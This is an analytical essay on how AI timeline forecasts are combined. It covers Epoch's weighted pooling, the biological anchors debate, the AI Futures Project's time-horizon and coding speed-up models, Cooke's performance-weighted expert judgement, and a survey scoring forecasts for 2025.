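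The weights matter little for the judgements, by contrast, because the five chances are close together, with odds between 0.67 and 1.70. The weighted average of the log odds is 0.29, which converts to odds of 1.34 to 1, or 57%, matching Epoch's figure. A linear pool also gives 57%. Using each respondent's weights in turn gives results between 54% and 59%, even though the weight on Cotra's personal forecast ranges from 0.05 to 0.47.

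Epoch warns that its combined timelines for the models are sensitive to the weights and even more sensitive to the pooling rule. For the 2050 figure, though, the weights matter more. Pooling the models with the geometric mean of odds lowers the result from 29% to 24%, a much smaller change than the difference between respondents 3 and 5.

Some of the inputs are also less reliable than they look. Karnofsky had put the chance at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. Epoch fitted its curve to the last two points and ignored the first. The curve gives 24% by 2030, which Karnofsky never stated, and Epoch cautions that it probably misses important parts of his view. The forecasts are also about different events, which no choice of weights can fix. Samotsvety's concerned a machine that could pass a demanding version of the Turing test, in which judges try to tell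 it from a person, while the AI Impacts survey asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).

### One line of reasoning in three places

Cotra's reasoning enters the review three times. Her model has half the weight in the first group. Her personal forecast, in the second group, comes from an updated version of the same model. Karnofsky's forecast draws on several models in the first group. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, on Cold Takes, he explains why he finds Cotra's method so useful despite agreeing with most criticisms of it.

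Epoch noticed that people who trusted Cotra's model tended to trust her personal forecast. Across the eight respondents, the correlation between the weights given to the two is 0.61, but it falls to 0.33 without respondent 3, who gave both the highest weight. With so few people, these figures only weakly support Epoch's remark, but the pattern makes sense because anyone persuaded by the biological anchors has a reason to trust both the model and the forecast.

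Double counting has little effect on the 57% figure. Leaving out Cotra's and Karnofsky's forecasts and rescaling the other three weights gives 59%. The greater danger is that readers will treat five forecasters in rough agreement as five separate confirmations. If two of them rely on the same calculation of what a brain can do, an error in that calculation affects both. Others may have relied on it too. Epoch notes that Samotsvety's dates had recently become much earlier, largely because its members had moved from outside-view models to inside-view ones, and Cotra's was the most prominent inside-view model.

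Epoch avoided one obvious form of double counting by keeping model-based forecasts separate from people's judgements. The model-based forecasts are meant to help a reader form a starting opinion, while the judgements show what people concluded after considering such models among other things. Averaging the two groups' results equally would give 25% of the total weight to Cotra's model directly and another 14.5% to her own forecast and Karnofsky's. Reducing those weights by the right amount would require knowing how much each forecaster had relied on her report, which can't be worked out from a probability alone.

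### Can two of the models be right?

Epoch's formula, like any credence-weighted sum, requires exactly one of the models to be right. If two models give chances of 60% and 20% by some date, and each has half the weight, the formula gives 40%.

| How the two models are related | Correct combination | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly one is right | Weighted average | 40% |
| They describe independent routes, and either is enough | 1 − 0.4 × 0.8 | 68% |
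| They describe independent conditions, and both are necessary | 0.6 × 0.2 | 12% |

The economist David Roodman reviewed Cotra's biological anchors report in 2020, and *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors* reproduces his main objection. He argued that the anchors contradict one another, although in principle they all measure the same thing. When several uncertain measurements concern one quantity, Bayesian reasoning multiplies their probability distributions and rescales the product, which favours values that all the measurements allow. Averaging the distributions discards that information. With the Bayesian method, two equally precise estimates centred on 10³² and 10³⁷ would combine to one centred on about 3 × 10³⁴, even if neither gave that value a high probability.

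The replies to Roodman on the forum where the review appeared are convincing, at least about the neural network anchors. These anchors are rival hypotheses about the first transformative system. A system that learns from feedback within minutes does not also need feedback that takes years, so multiplying the two distributions would produce a compromise inconsistent with both hypotheses. Roodman's method would suit the anchors if each were an independent measurement of a single requirement. The evolution anchor comes closer to that, since it could serve as a rough upper limit whichever of the others is right. Roodman's practical advice is sounder than his formula. He wanted Cotra to ask why the frameworks disagreed so widely, and he ended up favouring a single model that combined learning within a lifetime with an evolution-like search over designs.

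Epoch's five models fit the formula less well. Whole brain emulation is a different route to transformative AI, and it could succeed whether or not training a large network does. Adding it can therefore only raise the chance that at least one route works. If the printed 47% and 25% were the chances of two independent routes, the chance that at least one works by 2050 would be 60%. In a linear pool, however, emulation wrongly lowers the result, because 25% is less than 47%. A pool of just these two models with Epoch's weights gives 46%, a small drop because emulation has so little weight.

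Semi-informative priors estimate what someone should believe if they know only how much effort has gone into AI and that it hasn't yet succeeded. Their 11% could be right for that person, and Cotra's 47% could be right for someone who also knows about trends in computing. Choosing between the two figures is therefore closer to deciding how far to trust the extra evidence than to deciding which theory is true.

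The formula can still be used if its cases exclude each other and cover every possibility. For example, one case could be that scaling up existing methods works roughly as Cotra assumes, and the other that it doesn't. With even odds, and the base rate of 11% for the second case, the chance by 2050 is 0.5 × 47% + 0.5 × 11% = 29%, the same as with Epoch's weights. But 11% is probably too high for the second case. The base rate covers every way in which AI research might succeed, including the scaling of existing methods, and ruling that out should usually lower the chance of success by 2050. A forecaster who uses the formula therefore has to adjust each model's published figure to fit the case it represents.

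Scaling the weights to add to one hides the possibility that none of the models is right. Suppose someone thinks Cotra's model has a 30% chance of being essentially accurate and semi-informative priors 10%, and has no faith in the other three. If only one model can be right, there is a 60% chance that none is. Scaling turns the two weights into 0.75 and 0.25 and gives 38% by 2050. Without scaling, the two models contribute 15%, and the total is anywhere from 15% to 75%, depending on what the person expects if none of the models is right. Scaling amounts to assuming that the forecast in that case is also 38%, the weighted average of the two models. Cotra at least made the case explicit by reserving 10% for it.

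A reader who reviewed the framework under Cotra's announcement rejects averaging across models altogether. This reader thinks it is a mistake to average a date from Cotra's framework with one from economic trends, because the framework assumes so little that anyone who disagrees with it can change its inputs instead. For instance, a person who thinks that data will hold AI back more than computing power can raise the requirement and replace the forecast of algorithms with one of data collection. This would force people to state exactly where they disagree, and they would no longer need to decide whether the models are mutually exclusive. But it would also make every forecast depend on the same framework, and the growth rates had already shown how much harm one bad input could do there.

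### The dates since then

Most of the forecasts in Epoch's review have since moved earlier. The Metaculus median for AGI moved from 2039 in October 2022 to about 2033 in early 2026, and AI researchers' date for HLMI has also moved much earlier since the 2022 survey. In February 2026, Astral Codex Ten put the range of current discussion between the late 2020s and the 2040s, with later dates mostly coming from people who expect today's methods to fail. The LEAP experts' conditional median of 2050 is an exception.

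The dates moved earlier because the evidence about how quickly AI was improving had changed. Years without transformative AI should by themselves make a forecast later. Epoch's combined judgement gave a 10% chance by 2025 and 57% by 2050, so once 2025 had passed without it, the chance by 2050 should have fallen to (57 − 10) ÷ 90, or 52%, if nothing else had changed. Evidence about the speed of AI progress affects the inputs of models like Cotra's far more than it affects the long historical record behind the outside-view models.

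Later versions of Cotra's model give earlier dates. In 2023 Tom Davidson extended it to allow for AI that speeds up AI research, which moved the median ten years earlier, to 2043. In 2025 John Crox put Epoch's newer growth figures into Davidson's version and got 2030. Astral Codex Ten takes this as a sign that the model's structure was sound and that one badly estimated input spoiled the result. That is a fair reading of the growth data, which can be checked. The agreement between 2030 and other current forecasts is weaker support, because those forecasts respond to the same rapid progress, and nobody yet knows how much computation transformative AI requires.

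## Several methods and one final judgement: the AI Futures Project

At the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, the people who build the models also judge them, whereas Epoch's staff weighted models that other people had built. Each forecaster then publishes a final date, which can differ from the models' date.

The group is best known for AI 2027, a story from April 2025 in which an AI company has a superhuman coder by March 2027 and superintelligence soon afterwards. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) explains the estimates behind that date. It defines a superhuman coder as AI that can do any coding task in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The company must also be able to run 30 times as many copies as it has research engineers, using 5% of its computing power. The AI doesn't have to decide what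 to research.

Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic estimated the date with two models, then adjusted the results for what the models left out. Three professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch also gave estimates.

### Ten doublings or sixteen

The simpler model extends the trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, calls this length the time horizon. In early 2025, the best public AI model could complete tasks that take people 15 minutes with an 80% success rate.

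Nobody knows what horizon a superhuman coder would need. Lifland's median estimate was ten years, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years, while Jurkovic's median was six weeks. If a working year is 2,000 hours, the horizon has to double about ten times to reach Jurkovic's median and about sixteen times to reach Lifland's.

Lifland and Jurkovic also used judgement to set the doubling time at 4.5 months. METR's horizon had doubled about every 7 months since 2019 but every 3.5 months since the start of 2024, and a separate coding benchmark suggested 2.5 months. They then gave credence weights to three ways the trend might continue. The waiting times below are a simplified calculation from their median inputs.

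| How the trend continues | Lifland's weight | Jurkovic's weight | Months to a six-week horizon | Months to a ten-year horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | 0.45 | 0.40 | 29 | 37 |
| Every doubling takes 4.5 months | 0.45 | 0.50 | 45 | 73 |
| Each doubling takes 10% more time than the last | 0.10 | 0.10 | 71 | 168 |

Lifland's threshold is 80 times Jurkovic's. This adds 28 months to the wait if the doubling time is constant, but only 8 months if it shrinks. In the shrinking case, successive doublings take 4.5, 4.05, 3.65 months and so on, so their total never exceeds 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months. On that curve the horizon becomes infinite around the end of 2028, so no threshold can delay the superhuman coder much beyond that. The weight on the accelerating curve therefore also determines how much the other inputs matter.

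In *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, the computational physicist titotal points out that an AI with a horizon of one nanosecond would reach infinity on the same date. The forecasters replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, because doublings are supposed to get easier as AI becomes more capable. This is a reasonable defence of the curve, but the published model didn't link the two inputs.

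To show how little the data constrain the choice of curve, titotal drew six, each of which fits METR's results if one accepts a plausible reason for ignoring some of those results.

| Curve | Six-week horizon | Ten-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| The accelerating curve with Jurkovic's inputs, including faster research | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
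| The fast pace of 2024–25 continues | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Growth accelerates gently | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run trend continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Progress levels off | never | never |

titotal endorses none of these and doesn't consider them equally likely. But someone has to weight them, and METR's eleven data points can't do it. By now the curve in the first row has failed, since even the most capable models are far below a six-week horizon.

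### Seven gaps after a benchmark

Lifland and Jurkovic preferred a more complicated model that starts from RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering tasks. They estimated when AI would score 1.5, roughly the level of the best human, and then how long it would take to go from there to a superhuman coder.

The AI Futures Project fitted an S-shaped curve to past RE-Bench scores and got a date in 2026. To do this, they had to guess the highest possible score, which they put at about 2. When titotal let the data determine that limit, the curve implied that AI had already almost stopped improving. The simulation did not use the fitted date. Instead, Lifland entered a range from September 2025 to January 2031, and Jurkovic entered one from August 2025 to November 2026. Lifland later clarified in the write-up that the fit had only informed these ranges.

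The remaining distance consists of seven gaps. The table gives the median estimates in months, assuming AI keeps improving at its 2024 pace.

| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take people about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without ready-made tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
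| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Lower cost and higher speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| **Sum of medians** | **42.5** | **32.6** | **74.6** |

Lifland and Jurkovic had good data only for the length of tasks and for cost and speed. They estimated the other gaps "much less rigorously". FutureSearch's total is the largest even though its estimate for month-long tasks is the smallest. Its longer estimate for cost and speed accounts for some of the difference, but most comes from gaps with less evidence.

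The model has some protection against double counting. Each milestone includes all the earlier ones, so a gap covers only the additional time. The gap for connected projects is small because Lifland and Jurkovic thought an AI able to handle long tasks and complex codebases would already have most of the necessary skills.

The simulation also draws the lengths of the gaps with a positive correlation, because if one gap turns out to be hard to close, the others probably will too. Suppose two gaps each have an even chance of taking 2 or 10 months. If they are independent, the total has a 25% chance of being 4 months and a 25% chance of being 20. If they always match, both chances are 50%. The average is 12 months either way, but the correlation makes very early and very late dates more likely.

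### Later than both models

After running the models, the forecasters gave what they called "all-things-considered" estimates.

| Median date for a superhuman coder | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend in task length | 2027 | 2027 | – |
| Benchmark and gaps | 2028 | 2027 | 2032 |
| **All things considered** | **2030** | **2028** | **2033** |

No weighting of the two models can produce Lifland's median of 2030, because the median of a weighted average of two forecasts always lies between their medians. The extra years come from possibilities outside both models. Lifland and Jurkovic mention geopolitics and the wider economy but don't say how many years each adds, and titotal left the final estimates out of the critique because there was so little to examine.

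In *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, FutureSearch added about a year to its forecast because governments might intervene and AI companies might run into trouble or not make superhuman coders their top priority. FutureSearch also thinks that working inside a model makes it hard to consider every factor, which is a good reason to have a separate final step. The disadvantage is that a critic can't rerun somebody's judgement with different inputs, as they could with the model.

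The story's date was earlier than any of these final medians. Lifland and Jurkovic presented 2027 as one of the most likely years in the models, and the median can still fall later when the range of possible dates extends past 2050.

### One speed-up, two terms

Both models assume that AI will accelerate the research that improves AI. In Lifland's median inputs, AI multiplies the pace of research by 1.1 at the start and by 8.5 once there is a superhuman coder. This speedup applies to all three trend curves, so even the one with constant doubling times accelerates in calendar time. titotal describes the accelerating curve as "doubly squished".

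Another critic, in a discussion with Lifland, argued that this double acceleration counts the same evidence twice. One of the forecasters' reasons for the accelerating curve was that METR's doubling time had recently halved. But if AI is already speeding up research, as the model assumes, that speedup alone could explain the halving. The halving would then be no reason to add a second source of acceleration.

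Lifland answered that the two terms describe different mechanisms. AI can help researchers make progress faster, and separately, each doubling of the horizon may require less progress than the one before. In symbols,

doublings per month = (doublings per unit of progress) × (units of progress per month)

The accelerating curve raises the first factor and help from AI raises the second. METR's data show only their product, which had doubled. Any part of the increase that comes from AI's help cannot also count as evidence for the accelerating curve.

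In 2025 that part was probably small. Jurkovic estimated that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by 3–30%, and that algorithms accounted for half of all progress. At the top of that range, overall progress would be 15% faster, which leaves a factor of 2 ÷ 1.15 = 1.74 to explain. The accelerating curve may not explain the rest. METR suggested that companies had begun training AI specifically for longer tasks, which might give only a one-time boost, and with so few data points the change could also be partly noise.

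The halving was also the main reason Lifland and Jurkovic used a doubling time of 4.5 months, instead of 7, for all three curves. Someone who thinks the recent pace was a blip should therefore reject the shorter doubling time and also put less weight on acceleration. Treating these as two separate choices understates how much of the forecast depends on about a year of data.

In a longer reply to titotal, the forecasters agreed that the halving was weak evidence, but gave two other reasons why they should have put more than 45% on acceleration. An AI better than people at coding tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which doubling at a constant rate can never reach. Longer projects also depend more on general skills such as planning and correcting mistakes, so extending the horizon from one year to two may take less progress than extending it from one hour to two. titotal doubts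 this for language models, which have far more examples of short tasks to learn from. The two arguments don't use METR's recent results, so they avoid the double counting, but they have much less data behind them.

The two terms would both include AI's help if a forecaster measured the trend while AI was already speeding up research and then added that speedup again. Suppose the horizon doubles in 4 months while AI makes research 1.25 times as fast. Without AI, the doubling would have taken 5 months. A forecaster who overlooks AI's help will set the unaided doubling time at 4 months, and a simulation that then applies the speedup will predict the next doubling in 4 ÷ 1.25 = 3.2 months. This is faster than the observed pace, even though nothing has changed.

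In August 2026, the AI Futures Project corrected an error of this kind in its newer model. The model had assumed that AI's help had not changed the current pace of progress. According to the project, this was "increasingly false" and would have made the forecast too early. The critic's objection has therefore become more important as AI has become more useful to researchers.

titotal also ran the research speed-up backwards and found that it implied a multiplier of 0.6 in 2022, as if AI tools had been slowing researchers down. The cause was a programming error. Halfway to the superhuman coder, the code multiplied the pace of research by 3.06, when Lifland had intended 1.87. Lifland and Jurkovic say that fixing it moved the model's median about nine months later. Together with other corrections and improvements, it moved Lifland's median in the simpler model from August 2027 to November 2029,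 and lowered the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. The corrected median is close to the 2030 that Lifland had already chosen by judgement.

### From late 2029 to mid-2028

At the end of December 2025, the project replaced both models with one, the AI Futures Model. The new model dropped RE-Bench and changed the target to an automated coder, defined as AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using it for coding. This target is somewhat easier than the superhuman coder.

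| Forecast | Target | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2028 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |

Both medians moved to later dates in 2025, despite the easier target, and then moved about a year and a half earlier in three months. Kokotajlo's 2026 figures come from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which says Lifland's forecast moved by a similar amount. The news site AI Productivity gives Lifland's dates in *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026).

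The project doesn't combine its members' forecasts, but its website has to show one set of inputs by default. It used to show Lifland's. After news articles misreported how the forecasts had changed, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) set out the history in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, and the website switched to Kokotajlo's inputs to reduce confusion. For a visitor who never opens the settings, this gives Kokotajlo a trust weight of one.

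### Three anchors and one clock

The project's latest forecast appears to be the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, from August 2026. Until then, the AI Futures Model had used only METR's time horizon to estimate how capable an automated coder would have to be. The forecasters still disagreed about which horizon was enough and how sharply the trend would accelerate, so they added two more anchors, one based on coding speed-up and one on revenue.

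The coding speed-up is how much faster AI makes software engineers at AI companies. A factor of 1 means no help, so the forecasters extrapolate the excess above 1. Kokotajlo's median inputs for a simple version are a factor of 2 today, an excess that doubles every five months, and a factor of 20 for the automated coder. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

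The current factor is uncertain. A METR study found a value between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thinks this is too low because developers who expected AI to be useful were less likely to take part. In a survey, Anthropic staff put it at 4 on average, which Kokotajlo thinks is probably too high. With the other inputs unchanged, the waiting time varies with this factor as follows.

| Current speed-up | Months until it reaches 20 |
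|---|---|
| 1.04 (METR's lower figure) | 44 |
| 1.2 (METR's upper figure) | 33 |
| 2 (Kokotajlo's median) | 21 |
| 4 (Anthropic's staff) | 13 |

The project also had to judge the growth rate. Between two surveys of Anthropic's staff, the factor rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so its excess over 1 doubled about every two months. The project lengthened this doubling time to 3.5 months because Anthropic's Mythos Preview model was above the company's long-term trend. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly out of respect for the opinions of Lifland and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt. Kokotajlo's forecast therefore already includes Lifland's opinion, so averaging their two forecasts counts that opinion twice.

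The forecasters use Epoch's capabilities index for the revenue anchor. The leading AI company's annual revenue has so far grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index. They extend this relationship until it reaches the revenue they would expect of a company that has just built an automated coder. One reader of the update trusts this anchor least, because trial projects and financing deals could increase revenue while AI's abilities stay the same. Competition could also hold revenue down while abilities improve.

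Each forecaster weights the three anchors, and the model combines them in a linear pool. Coding speed-up gets the most weight because the AI Futures Project thinks it has the clearest threshold and the steadiest trend. According to a reader quoting the project's model website, Kokotajlo gives this anchor a weight of 49.9%, with a median of October 2027 for the automated coder. Another reader objected that even a very large speed-up doesn't show that AI can work without people. The reply was that AI will take over coding gradually, so the speed-up indicates how much of the work it already does.

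Kokotajlo was struck that all three anchors gave nearly the same date "independently". The anchors have some separate sources of error. Engineers may exaggerate how much AI helps them, but this doesn't affect METR's tests, and neither the engineers' reports nor the tests depend on what customers pay. The agreement is therefore some evidence that no single one of these errors badly distorts the date.

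But the anchors also have much in common. A better AI model tends to raise all three measures at once, because it completes longer tasks, saves engineers more time and attracts more customers. Each anchor sets the level of ability an automated coder needs, but all three rely on the same model of computing power and research progress to estimate when AI will reach that level. If progress were a third slower than this model assumes, a wait of 14 months would become 21 months for every anchor, and the three dates would still agree. Cotra's biological anchors had the same weakness.

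The three anchors also share a forecaster. Kokotajlo guessed the inputs for all of them, without working out the resulting dates. The project says its members tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but may still have been biased towards their existing views. It also says Lifland had seen the simple speed-up model's results before choosing his inputs for that anchor. Asking different people to set the inputs for each anchor would be a better test. If the dates still agreed, one person's expectations could not be the reason, though the shared clock still could be.

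Kokotajlo also compares the date with progress since AI 2027 was published. The project estimates that AI has advanced at 70–90% of the pace in the story, depending on which measures it includes and how it combines them. At 75%, the 21 months from April 2025 to the start of 2027 become 28, which puts the automated coder in mid-2027. Kokotajlo treats this as further agreement, but coding speed-up is one of the measures of pace, so the comparison partly repeats evidence from the main anchor.

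### Adjusting the new model

A linear pool doesn't become more confident when its parts agree, so Kokotajlo narrowed the range slightly by hand. He also moved the date one month earlier because of the comparison with AI 2027. Narrowing the range makes sense only to the extent that the anchors are independent. They share a clock and inputs, so only a small narrowing is justified.

Lifland adjusted in the other direction, because the model might contain unknown mistakes and a shortage of training data could slow progress. In 2025 a similar adjustment had moved his date from the model's December 2028 to 2030, and he now thinks 2030 is closer to the truth. This is encouraging, but the event hasn't happened, so he is comparing an old judgement with a newer one. He adjusted less this time because the new model has had more testing.

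Brendan Halstead thought the model was overconfident, so he lowered its probability of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. He would get roughly the same results by giving the model a credence weight of 0.86 to 0.89 and assuming that, if the model is wrong, no automated coder will arrive before 2035. Writing the adjustment that way would let readers see the assumption and replace it with their own.

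The forecasters also changed the question for their final estimates. Previously, some had allowed for governments or companies slowing AI down, and others hadn't. In August they agreed to forecast what would happen if AI advanced as fast as technically possible. FutureSearch's main reasons in 2025 for adding a year would therefore no longer apply, and the new question may explain part of any difference between the old and new dates.

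A reader of the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* asked whether OpenAI's new Astra model had affected the forecast. The answer was no, because the forecast already accounts for stronger systems appearing every few months. Moving the date earlier for a release that only keeps to the expected trend would count the same progress twice.

Another reader noticed that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts weren't getting closer together, even though both men see the same evidence and use the same model. Lifland agreed that this was "somewhat concerning". They could look for the cause by swapping their inputs to the model one at a time, which would show how much of the gap comes from each input. Any gap that remained would come from their final adjustments.

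## Performance weights and structured discussion: Cooke's method, IDEA and Delphi

The AI Futures Project's procedure doesn't determine whether Kokotajlo's or Lifland's forecast should count for more. Analysts in other fields have faced the same problem with experts on subjects such as melting ice sheets and the arrival of Asian carp in Lake Erie. Some analysts test the experts and use the results to weight their estimates. Others let the experts compare their reasons and revise their answers, then give the revised answers equal weight.

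### Twenty questions with known answers

Roger Cooke's method of testing experts is called the classical model. As Cooke (2022) describes it in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, an analyst asks each expert about the quantities of interest and about test quantities from the same field. The analyst knows the true values of the test quantities or will soon learn them.

For each quantity, the expert gives five values, called quantiles. The expert should think there is a 5% chance that the truth lies below the lowest value, a 25% chance that it lies below the second, and 50%, 75% and 95% chances that it lies below the third, fourth and fifth. The five values divide the possible answers into six intervals with probabilities of 5%, 20%, 25%, 25%, 20% and 5%. Over twenty test questions, we should expect about one true answer in the lowest interval, four in the next, and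 so on.

The analyst then measures how far the actual shares depart from the expected ones. If sᵢ is the share of true answers that fell in interval i, pᵢ is the probability of that interval and N is the number of questions, the departure is

r = 2N × (s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + … + s₆ ln(s₆/p₆))

A perfect match gives an r of 0. An expert's statistical accuracy is the chance of an r at least as large as the expert's if the stated probabilities are right and the questions are independent. The analyst looks this chance up in a chi-square distribution with five degrees of freedom. Statistical accuracy runs from 1 for a perfect match down to almost 0.

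An expert could score well on accuracy by giving very wide ranges, so the analyst also measures informativeness by comparing the expert's probabilities with an even spread over the range of plausible values. On a scale from 0 to 100, an expert whose 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles are 5, 25, 50, 75 and 95 scores zero, because somebody with no knowledge would give the same answers. An expert who gives 40, 45, 50, 55 and 60 scores 1.15. The range has to contain every expert's answers, so one expert's informativeness depends partly on what the others said.

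The expert's weight is the product of the two scores if statistical accuracy reaches a chosen cut-off, and zero otherwise. The analyst scales the weights to add to one, then takes a weighted average of the experts' probability distributions, which is called a linear pool. The table shows three fictitious experts with a cut-off of 0.05.

| | Expected | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answers below the 5% value | 1 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
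| Between 5% and 25% | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Between 25% and 50% | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Between 50% and 75% | 5 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Between 75% and 95% | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Above the 95% value | 1 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| r | 0 | 3.2 | 8.4 | 30.1 |
| Statistical accuracy | 1 | 0.67 | 0.13 | 0.00001 |
| Informativeness | | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Product | | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.00003 |
| **Weight** | | **0.77** | **0.23** | **0** |

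Cleo gives the narrowest ranges, but twelve of the twenty answers fall outside her 90% ranges. Cooke designed the scores so that high informativeness cannot make up for such poor statistical accuracy. Within a panel, informativeness usually varies by less than a factor of three, while statistical accuracy varies by several orders of magnitude.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo put the chance of AGI by 2035 at 30%, 50% and 90%. Equal weights give 57%, and the performance weights give 35%.

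The result also depends on the length of the test. With ten questions and answers in the same proportions, Ben's accuracy score would have been 0.52 instead of 0.13, because a short test can't distinguish moderate overconfidence from bad luck. His weight would have doubled to 0.46, and the forecast would have been 39%. Cooke uses ten questions by default to spare the experts a longer test, and he says a test of that length reveals only gross differences between them.

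The analyst also has to choose the cut-off. Many pick the one at which the combined forecast scores best on the test questions. According to Cooke, this typically leaves only one or two experts with any weight. In the example, a cut-off of 0.2 would make Ana's 30% the panel's answer.

Cooke has two reasons for scoring all of an expert's answers together. First, over many questions, experts who want the most weight do best by stating what they believe. Second, scoring each question separately can miss obvious failures. An expert who gives heads a probability of one half on each of 100 coin tosses gets the same total score whether the coin lands heads fifty times or a hundred, although a hundred heads would show that the probabilities were wrong.

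### The same experts on new questions

Cooke lists 58 studies from 2006 to 2021, with 615 experts and 693 test questions in total. Combined forecasts that used performance weights scored higher than equally weighted ones on informativeness in 56 studies, on statistical accuracy in 45, and on the product of the two scores in 53. But the analysts used the same questions to set the weights and to judge the result, which favored performance weights.

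Even with that advantage, performance weights sometimes failed. In a study labelled "Nebraska", statistical accuracy fell from 0.37 with equal weights to 0.03 with performance weights. In another, labelled "Spain", it was below 0.0001 with both kinds of weights. If nobody on a panel gives reliable ranges, there may be no good way to weight its members.

A fairer comparison needs questions that played no part in setting the weights. The quantities analysts want to know seldom become known in time, so researchers split the test questions, set the weights with some of them and score the combined forecasts on the rest. Cooke reports that the latest such comparison rejected the hypothesis of no difference between the two weightings at a significance level of about two in ten million. That is strong evidence that performance weights help on new questions, but it doesn't show how much, because a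 small but regular gain across many studies could produce an equally extreme figure.

Cooke and his colleagues also tested, without combining forecasts, whether luck could explain the differences between experts. If it could, it would not matter which expert gave which answer. They shuffled the answers among the members of each panel, a thousand times per study, and checked where the real panel's average accuracy ranked among the shuffled ones. If only luck were involved, the 58 percentile ranks, each between 0 and 1, should add up to about 29. They added up to 44, and the probability of getting such a high total by luck is less than one in a hundred billion. Some experts are therefore more accurate than others, though Cooke estimates that luck could explain the differences in a fifth to a quarter of the studies.

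These results come from the method's inventor, who acknowledges several difficulties. Splitting ten questions leaves very few for setting the weights, there are many possible ways to split them, and the comparison cannot include the optimised cut-off that analysts often use in practice. The shuffling test shows that skill differs from person to person, but a crude set of weights could still misjudge who has it. All of this evidence also concerns other test questions, so it doesn't establish whether an expert who gives good ranges for last year's ice loss will do so for the sea level in 2100.

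### What 421 forecasters expected of 2025

AI forecasts that have already come true or failed could serve as test questions. The website AI Digest asked 421 people, recruited mostly through X and its newsletter, to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI reviewed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Most respondents were junior. Half thought HLMI would arrive by 2030, and 90% by 2040.

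The participants forecast the best scores on five benchmarks related to AI research, the combined revenue of three AI companies, and the share of Americans who would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. For each question, between 111 and 149 of them also gave a valid range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer.

| Question | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% ranges that contained the outcome |
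|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 72% | 88% | 81% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 41% | 77% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 58% |
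| Americans most worried about technology | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

On average, about 77% of the ranges contained the outcome, close to the intended 80%. The respondents did best on benchmarks and worst on revenue, which was nearly twice their median estimate. They also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of its models' dangers. They gave 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and only 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and OpenAI raised all three ratings.

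An analyst who wanted to set weights with these questions would have to check how each answer was determined. The starting revenue figure included a number for OpenAI from August 2024, and Epoch AI puts the true total at the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. Respondents who knew this had an advantage that had little to do with their understanding of AI. The starting score for FrontierMath came from OpenAI's own tests and the final one from Epoch AI's, which tend to give lower results. OpenAI also dropped persuasion from its list of dangers in April, so nobody could score the forecasts on that question.

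The questions are also too closely related for Cooke's accuracy score, which assumes they are independent. Suppose a forecaster gives every interval the right probability, but one advance in training raises ten benchmarks together, so all ten results land in the same interval. Even if it is one of the two middle intervals, r is 20 × ln 4 = 27.7 and the score is 0.00004, so the forecaster would fail any usual cut-off. Real benchmarks don't move together this closely, but a fair test would still need questions from several years and several subjects.

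### From next year's scores to a distant date

The survey also gives some direct evidence on whether a short test can help choose between timelines. Epoch AI compared scores on the benchmark questions between respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 and those who expected it later. The first group averaged −0.01 and the second 0.06, on a scale where individual scores ran from about −6 to 2. A difference this small could easily arise by chance (p = 0.39). Weights set from these scores would barely change the balance between early and late dates.

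One reason is that people can agree about benchmarks but disagree about what they mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize who has argued that AGI is several decades away. Much of their disagreement is over how closely benchmark scores track progress towards HLMI, so both could forecast next year's scores perfectly and still differ by decades on when HLMI will arrive.

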